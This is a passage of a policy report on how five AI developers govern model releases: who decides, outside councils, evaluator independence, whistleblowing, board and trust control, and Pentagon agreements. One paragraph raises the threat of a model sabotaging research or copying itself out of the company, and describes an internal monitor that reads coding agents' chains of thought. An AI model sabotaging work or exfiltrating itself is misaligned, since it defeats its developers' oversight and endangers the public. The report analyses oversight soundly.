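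It is also unclear whether the staff work behind these recommendations is stable. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute arose while OpenAI was deciding how dangerous Astra was. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its announcement, *Path to Astra*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it was still implementing its framework, while Google DeepMind described its own as fully implemented.

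Google DeepMind's claim is hard to check because its April 2026 framework doesn't identify who makes the decisions. Under the framework, external releases go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. An earlier version named three bodies that might review and approve a response when a model reached a warning level: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The AGI Safety Council was also supposed to periodically review how the company applied the framework. These councils may still do this work, but the current framework doesn't name any of them as the decision-maker.

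Meta's 2025 framework left releases to an unspecified "leadership team", but the April 2026 version names two officials. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer. Either can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, but a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, which gives Meta an identifiable person to hold responsible. It is unclear whether the director could block a model over the objection of the Chief AI Officer, who presumably also has to deliver competitive models.

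xAI's framework of August 2025 does link releases to benchmark results, and it assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers. But xAI also reserves the possibility that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals, without saying who would weigh them. xAI has since updated the framework, and it did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, so its practice may be better than the document suggests. The EU code's safety chapter, which xAI signed, calls for clearly assigned responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. xAI may have given regulators an answer that it has not given the public.

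If a developer finds internally that a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders may not hear of it. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body in that case. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. State laws may require some disclosure anyway.

### Outside advisory councils

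Outside councils have even less power over releases. OpenAI consults an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI about mental health, parental controls and related subjects. In its survey response, OpenAI listed the council's subjects but did not say who its members are, what they are paid or whether they may publish their advice. Such a council could improve how ChatGPT responds to a distressed teenager, but OpenAI's framework gives it no role in deciding whether a model is safe to launch.

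In December 2025 OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Such people would be useful judges of a model like Astra, but it is not public whether they had any part in that decision.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a national security advisory council that included former legislators and senior officials. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the council no role. The only outside advice the policy mentions before a decision is feedback from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise", which Anthropic will usually seek but doesn't have to follow.

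The company chooses the members of these councils, decides what to show them and can ignore their recommendations. Their advice can still be useful, but outsiders can judge it only if the company publishes the councils' terms of reference and some of their recommendations.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators test the model themselves, so they can find things that the company missed. The developer usually chooses the evaluators and sets the terms. The table shows what companies disclosed about the flagship models that the Future of Life Institute assessed in its 2026 index.

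| Developer and model | Outside testers | Payment | Fullest access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Pre-release versions, with the full chain of thought in alignment tests | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, and US and UK government institutes | Offered to all, though some decline | A version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests | Testers may publish pre-release findings after OpenAI's review |
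| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Yes | A version without the relevant filters | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Scale AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Not stated | A version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

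At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access. Both companies also capped testers' queries, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers. A good team can find serious problems in that time, but finding none is only modest reassurance.

The survey asked companies whether each evaluator was free of financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency. These are different problems, since a firm that shares no directors or owners with a developer may still need that developer's fees to survive.

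OpenAI gave the most informative answer. It listed METR and the US and UK government institutes as free of all three. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular appeared only on the list of organisations without governance ties, and OpenAI didn't say whether those organisations depended on it commercially. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, were on none of the lists.

METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it was short of capacity and already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI. So among the testers OpenAI named, only the two government institutes passed all three parts of the test. Private evaluators did much of the testing, and OpenAI didn't describe any of those that tested GPT-5.5 as fully independent.

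Google DeepMind said that it checks each tester's independence, including governance and commercial dependency, but it did not give results for individual firms. Anthropic and Meta did not answer the question. Meta's omission matters because, when asked about testers with no financial or governance ties, it named Scale AI, which tested whether Muse Spark resists harmful requests. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's Chief AI Officer. Scale's tests may have been good, but they were not free of such ties.

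OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that payment never depends on what an evaluator finds. OpenAI added that it doesn't regard free use of its models as a financial incentive, since evaluators mainly use it for the tests. These are good rules, but an evaluator that wants another contract next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with the client, even if its fee for this year's report is fixed. Apollo Research tested models for three of the five developers, so it may depend on the industry as a whole.

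Anthropic excludes external reviewers of its risk reports if their team relies wholly on continued work from Anthropic and its peers for its income and standing. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice. The trust can also request a review itself.

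The reviewers see nearly the whole report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. On paper, these are the strongest terms any of the five developers offers. However, Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The threshold finding of November 2026 made a required review more likely, but Anthropic based the finding partly on future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model triggers the rule.

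OpenAI lets outside evaluators publish freely about tests they run on a released model. For tests before release, evaluators are bound by a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. These controls need not distort the findings. After one such review, METR stated that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response. Google DeepMind discloses less, publishing only its own high-level summaries of what outside testers found.

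Testing a model is also different from checking the developer's own tests. For these models, none of the five companies mentioned an independent review of whether its internal evaluations were accurate and well designed. METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report came closer to this. Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028, but these will check whether a company followed its framework and the law. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

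*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026. Four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are to work as "embedded assessors" of OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover talks with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If assessors can follow a model through its development, they should learn more than they could from a few weeks with a nearly finished one. They will also work closely with the people they assess, which is presumably why the protocols include cool-off periods.

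In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after broad internal deployment, which the survey defines as many teams having access for normal use. Meta said its external tests were complete before that point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say.

The tests could still have delayed the public launch of GPT-5.5, but they came too late to prevent harm from its use inside OpenAI. Such late testing would matter most for a model that could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. In its reply, OpenAI acknowledged that internal deployment becomes a meaningful source of risk as models reach High cyber capability. It said it was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards, and that an automated monitor reads the full record of its standard internal coding agents, including their chains of thought. The monitor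 provides real protection, though OpenAI itself built and runs it.

Companies may also change a model after the last round of tests. Google DeepMind disclosed that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card didn't mention them. The changes were probably harmless, but the testers and the public were relying on results from a slightly different model.

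### Staff as a check

Employees are present throughout and see things that outsiders don't. At OpenAI, staff can read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's findings and recommendations, within confidentiality limits, so some could notice if leadership rejected the group's advice. Anthropic gives the complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to staff with regular clearance, all of whom were entitled to the complete report until July 2026. Anthropic said it narrowed access because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

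California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Companies set their own rules for any reporting the law doesn't cover.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies for staff who want to report concerns. Anthropic's policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic also has a broader whistleblowing policy that it has not published. In its Raising Concerns Policy, updated in January 2026, OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and provide an update within 30.

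Google publishes a code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, and has described more of its rules to the Future of Life Institute. Meta publishes a summary of its whistleblower policy and in 2026 was still developing procedures for AI risks. xAI has no public whistleblower policy, though it says its employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

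The institute scored the policies on 29 items, each out of ten. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The first three are too close to rank with confidence, and Google's score depends largely on answers that outsiders can't compare with the full policy. The individual items are more useful. OpenAI received only two points for protecting people who report that the company deceived evaluators or regulators, or suppressed safety results. Anthropic received ten for that but none for protecting staff who go to the media after other channels fail. No company scored any points for checking for retaliation after an investigation ends, or for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works. The institute notes that large companies such as Microsoft and Siemens, by contrast, publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

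A good policy also does little for an employee whose contract forbids criticism. Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will let people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI says it uses such clauses only when they bind both sides, and that its confidentiality clauses allow reports to managers and regulators. This is a change from its earlier clauses, some of which let it take back departing employees' shares. Those clauses caused public disputes that led to a campaign for a "right to warn" in June 2024.

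Meta has gone furthest in enforcing a clause of this kind. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. The case is not about the safety of an AI model, and Meta might treat a report on model safety differently, but an employee deciding whether to speak publicly would have good reason to consider the ruling.

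Other cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination, and the timing doesn't show that her opposition played a part. A Google DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him unfairly for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. Allegations like these shouldn't count as findings. In another British case, a tribunal rejected a Google sales manager's claim that the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing.

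In July 2025, anonymous xAI insiders gave *Business Insider* documents about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. The institute had found no public response from xAI by late 2025. The leak suggests that at least some staff did not trust the internal channels for raising concerns, or did not think they had any.

The institute found no publicly reported cases of retaliation at Anthropic, but the company has disclosed breaches of its own policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the risk had been minimal and began tracking the gaps in its testing. It also extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter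 interval had led to rushed work.

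## Who controls the boards?

Whether a board would overrule its executives on a safety question depends on who elects most of the directors, what the law requires them to consider, who can undo the arrangement, and whether anyone at board level can halt a release. The table summarizes these factors for the five companies.

| Developer | Who elects most directors | What directors must consider | Who can undo the arrangement | Who can halt a release at board level |
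| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, though one of its four seats needs a board committee's consent | Stockholders' finances, the people affected and the public purpose | The trustees and stockholders together, or a large supermajority of stockholders alone (2023 terms) | The full board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The same three, but only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, within conditions agreed with two attorneys general | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
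| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | The interests of the company and its stockholders | Page and Brin | Alphabet's full board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The interests of the company and its stockholders | Zuckerberg | The full board |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | The interests of the company and its stockholders | Musk | SpaceX's full board |

Outside investors can't choose most of the directors at any of the five companies, so all five are fairly well protected from impatient shareholders. They differ mainly in whether anyone can restrain the people who run them.

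### What directors of a benefit corporation owe

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group must consider the stockholders' finances, the company's public purpose, and the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The law assigns no weights to these considerations. Directors meet the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model as too dangerous, a court would almost certainly accept the decision. It would probably also accept a decision to release the same model after a careful look at the risks.

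The duty matters most when someone offers the company a lot of money to act against its purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis thought refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

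Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, not the people a model might harm. They must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Before Anthropic's flotation, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) announced in May. Now an investor needs only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price of $83. Many pension funds could therefore bring a case, but they would struggle to win because the directors have so much discretion.

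### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic did not think benefit-corporation status was enough. Under that status alone, directors may consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this is a problem for a company whose product may do great harm to people who have no contract with it and so cannot demand better terms. To address this, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees.

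The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but gives it no claim on profits. At first it could elect one of five directors. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the company's final prospectus.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees must also consult the directors and the chief executive about whom to appoint.

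Only one of Anthropic's first five trustees, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The original group included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre, but none of the current four built their reputation in that field. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds matter more if they have to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous than if their job is to choose directors who will ask the right people.

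The trustees' job is mostly to choose directors. Anthropic's share registration gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can request information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. As the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust's directors a chance to object.

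Outsiders have had to piece much of this together. In early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement, which sets out the trust's internal rules, nor a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined. As loops pointed out, the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. On 22 October the rules were still largely secret, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. The share registration, filed on 26 October, and the final prospectus described the trust's rights and appointments much more fully. But a summary in a prospectus is a poor substitute for the agreement itself, especially on who can abolish the trust.

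### What the flotation changed

Anthropic sold the public 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, including the additional shares the underwriters chose to buy under their option. Class A is one of five share classes described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
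| A | Public investors, the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors, one with a committee's consent | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

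The main novelty is the Class F share, which gives the founders a majority in every general stockholder vote, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock does not dilute that majority. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of these shares, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still more than half of the general vote.

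If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would from then on serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain power relative to everyone else as the founders leave.

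The flotation seems to have weakened the trust for now, and headlines saying that it "controls" the board overstate its power. The trust fills three seats outright and nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. When loops described the board in October, before the new charter, the trust appeared to hold all four seats without any such condition.

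Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. According to KSL, it qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's independence from investors has therefore helped give a founder influence over one of the trust's own seats.

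Anthropic's large business partners have money at stake but few votes. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the offering. As Zinner notes, suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and computing capacity that don't come from their shares, though this is not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

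### How a disputed release would play out

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the directors chosen by the trust think it is too dangerous. The founders could not use their 50.1% to decide the matter, because stockholders don't vote on releases. The board usually hears about such decisions only afterwards, so the directors who object would have to pass a motion to stop the release.

The founders can probably count on the three directors elected by the general vote, and the trust can count on its own three because it can replace any who waver. If the founders and the trust disagree, the seventh director would probably have the deciding vote.

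| Seventh director | Votes to stop the release | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sides with the trust's three | 4 to 3 | The board stops the release |
| Sides with the founders' three | 3 to 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Seat empty | 3 to 3 | The motion fails and the release goes ahead |

A tie favours the founders because management has already made its decision. Under the charter in force before the flotation, the chief executive could also break ties. This could easily have mattered, because one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026, five months after Jay Kreps resigned from the board.

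If the motion passed, the board could order Amodei to withhold the model and dismiss him if he refused. The founders could not remove the trust's directors in response. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust could not remove that director without the nominating committee's consent. The trust and the founders can each block the other from taking over the board, and the seventh director, whom neither side can appoint alone, casts the deciding vote when they disagree.

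The result would be different if Anthropic's case for the release relied heavily on marginal risk, because the trust would then have to approve the risk report. The trustees could refuse approval themselves, whatever the seventh director thought. This is the trust's clearest power over a model, but it comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter.

### Who could remove the trust?

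According to Morley and colleagues, the 2023 arrangement allowed the trust's powers to be changed in three ways. The trustees could agree changes with the stockholders. They could also agree changes with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, so this route should now be closed. Third, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave its size in their public accounts of the trust.

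Critics considered the third route a fatal weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Others regard the same provision as a strength. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's and singled out the power of a supermajority of investors to terminate the arrangement. If trustees who answer to nobody went badly wrong, someone would need a way to stop them. The disagreement is about whether misguided trustees or greedy investors are the greater danger, and the answer depends a lot on how large the supermajority is.

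The flotation may have made this provision, which was meant to protect investors from the trustees, more useful to the founders. If the provision counts general votes, outside investors can no longer reach a majority by themselves, let alone a supermajority. The founders would start with 50.1%. To reach two-thirds (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they own.

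Employees may also have some influence. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that the new employee stock would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is secure only as long as employees support it or disagree with the founders. Employees offer some protection because many join Anthropic out of worry about AI, but most also own stock whose value depends on releasing models.

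### OpenAI's Foundation

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Nobody disputed the directors' authority to dismiss him, but they lost because the company could not function without its staff. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake to protect, but its decisions could also be reversed if enough employees threatened to leave.

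On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, slightly more than the Foundation, and employees and other investors hold the rest. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

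The recapitalisation needed the consent of two attorneys general. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, oversees charities incorporated in the state, and California's, Rob Bonta, oversees those with assets there. Both had the power to challenge the deal, and they used it to obtain conditions that no other developer has accepted:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
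- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and receives its information on safety.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the committee, must have no seat on the company's board.
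- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

On paper, OpenAI's board has the strongest safety mandate of the five, because its directors may not weigh a danger against lost profits, as Anthropic's may. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, but there is no public sign that the committee can halt a release without the rest of the board.

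OpenAI's weakness is that its two boards have mostly the same members. When OpenAI recapitalised, Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other three committee members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both, so they had to oversee the risks of a business they also directed. The attorneys general required a second separate director by October 2026, but even then most of the Foundation's directors could still sit on both boards.

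There is also little evidence of how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. A committee can be effective without issuing a veto, because staff who expect one will fix problems earlier. But if a committee publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is effective or passive.

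The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success and intends to spend its wealth on charitable work, so halting an important model could reduce the money available for that work. Its directors may sincerely believe the charity does more good with a larger endowment, which could make the conflict of interest harder to notice. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, since they hold no equity and the trust's share doesn't entitle it to profits.

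The conditions can also be renegotiated. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but a company can confidentially file draft listing documents with the regulator, as Anthropic did in June, so preparations may be further along than is publicly known. If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus should reveal much more about the Foundation's rights, and any last-minute changes to those rights will deserve attention.

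### Google, Meta and xAI

Alphabet and Meta both use founder shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, and both sit on its board. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes and is its chairman and chief executive. Page and Brin together, and Zuckerberg alone, can choose their company's directors without owning a majority of the shares or getting any other shareholder's agreement.

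Neither company is a benefit corporation, but this does not oblige its directors to release a dangerous model. Ordinary company law gives them wide discretion, and a board could easily argue that a catastrophe would hurt shareholders. The difference is that nobody at board level is specifically assigned safety and given the power to stop a launch. In 2024 some Alphabet shareholders proposed formally making the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI. The proposal failed. Page and Brin together have enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal.

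After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders spent years seeking more legal independence, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Today Google DeepMind has no separate board that could defend a decision to hold back a model if Alphabet wanted to release it.

xAI had a formal public purpose and gave it up. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own founding mission. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and directors of a wholly owned subsidiary generally run it in the interests of its parent, so what matters is who controls SpaceX. Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes with less than half of its equity.

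Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's founder share with the arrangements of Zuckerberg and Musk, and the comparison is fair as far as outside investors are concerned. A founder with a secure majority can accept losses for the sake of safety that other shareholders would not tolerate, but can also overrule everyone who urges caution. Anthropic's founders, however, share the board with a trust that fills at least three seats. Nobody at Meta or SpaceX is in a comparable position to oppose Zuckerberg or Musk.

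### Are the special structures worth having?

Morley and colleagues argue for Anthropic's design. The law does not yet constrain AI developers as it does other powerful industries, so a company that wants to be responsible has to bind itself. Directors chosen by disinterested trustees can put safety first without worrying that investors will replace them. Morley and colleagues were Anthropic's lawyers, which is a reason for caution, but their point about incentives holds regardless. Gadinis's example of Twitter also supports it, because a board that may consider only the price has no good reason to refuse a very high offer.

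Gadinis is more sceptical about how much the trust can do. He told Ortutay that the trustees can't determine everyday decisions, and that if they disagree with the directors they must go through the effort of removing them, "and they may not be able to remove a majority". He expects the publicity that comes with a stock market listing to be as powerful an incentive as anything in Anthropic's structure, because investors will ask questions and companies will want to answer them. That seems optimistic about safety, since investors will ask about risks to revenue but have less reason to ask about harm to other people.

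The stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is so vague that almost any decision can be described as serving it, including releasing a risky model before a less careful rival does. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and so fail to ask how anyone would measure the benefit. She thinks the real test comes when benefiting the public is costly. Trustees and foundation directors who choose their own successors may share the company's assumptions, and voters and users cannot replace them.

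The two benefit corporations differ most in enforcement. Morley and colleagues name only Anthropic and certain groups of long-term stockholders as able to enforce the trust's terms. The trust exists to balance these parties' interests against everyone else's, so they have little reason to sue if the trustees are too lenient. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so an attorney general can take it to court on the public's behalf. Jennings and Bonta extracted real concessions in 2025, though an elected official may lack the time or expertise to challenge a decision about an AI model, and may be slow to act. No public official has a comparable role in Anthropic's trust.

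## What have the companies agreed to supply to the US government?

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025. Two years earlier, OpenAI's and Google's published rules would have prohibited much of the work.

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then deleted the ban without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). In February 2025, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It had adopted the ban in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

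Anthropic and Meta made exceptions to their usage rules for particular customers. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, but the Llama licence still forbade military use by everyone else. Anthropic's government work may have started before its rules changed. Poulson writes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic had collaborated with the CIA since at least late 2023, though "collaborated" could mean anything from a trial to regular use.

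The old bans on military use were public, but once a company decides case by case what the military may do with its models, the limits are mostly in contracts that few outsiders see.

### The prototype agreements of 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The companies were to build prototypes for combat and office work, including AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

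All four awards are prototype "other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that the Pentagon uses these to pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. They are quicker to sign and easier to change, but harder for outsiders to follow. The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase LLC. It doesn't mention xAI, but AIQ Phase LLC must be xAI's contracting entity, since xAI is the only one of the four companies otherwise unaccounted for.

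The $200 million figure for each of these agreements is a ceiling, the most that the government may spend under it. Many headlines called them "$200 million contracts", including the headline of Google's own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). The amount the government has legally committed to pay is called an obligation, and it can stay far below the ceiling for the whole life of the agreement. At the time of the awards, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or about $8 million in total, which is 1% of the combined ceilings.

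The public record shows almost no growth in these obligations since then. By 31 March 2026 the obligation to OpenAI had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, according to *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* on HigherGov, a website that compiles procurement records. HigherGov's latest entries for the other three companies date from August 2025 and show no change from the original amounts. OpenAI's figure is more informative because by March the company had also agreed to put its models on classified networks. Either the Pentagon had not yet committed money for that work, or it was paying in a way that this record doesn't show.

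OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payment at that time came from a different agreement. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, agreed to pay it $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", and obligated the whole sum. Poulson found almost no public discussion of this agreement. He partly blames the disclosure rules, because the government's main spending website leaves out "other transaction" agreements, and the database that does include them now requires a login.

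These amounts are tiny for the companies. Poulson cites a March 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue was $19 billion. That is more than 9,000 times what the Pentagon had obligated to Anthropic under the prototype agreement. If the agreements gave either the Pentagon or the developers influence over the other, that influence probably did not come from the money paid so far.

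### What The Intercept's lawsuit brought out

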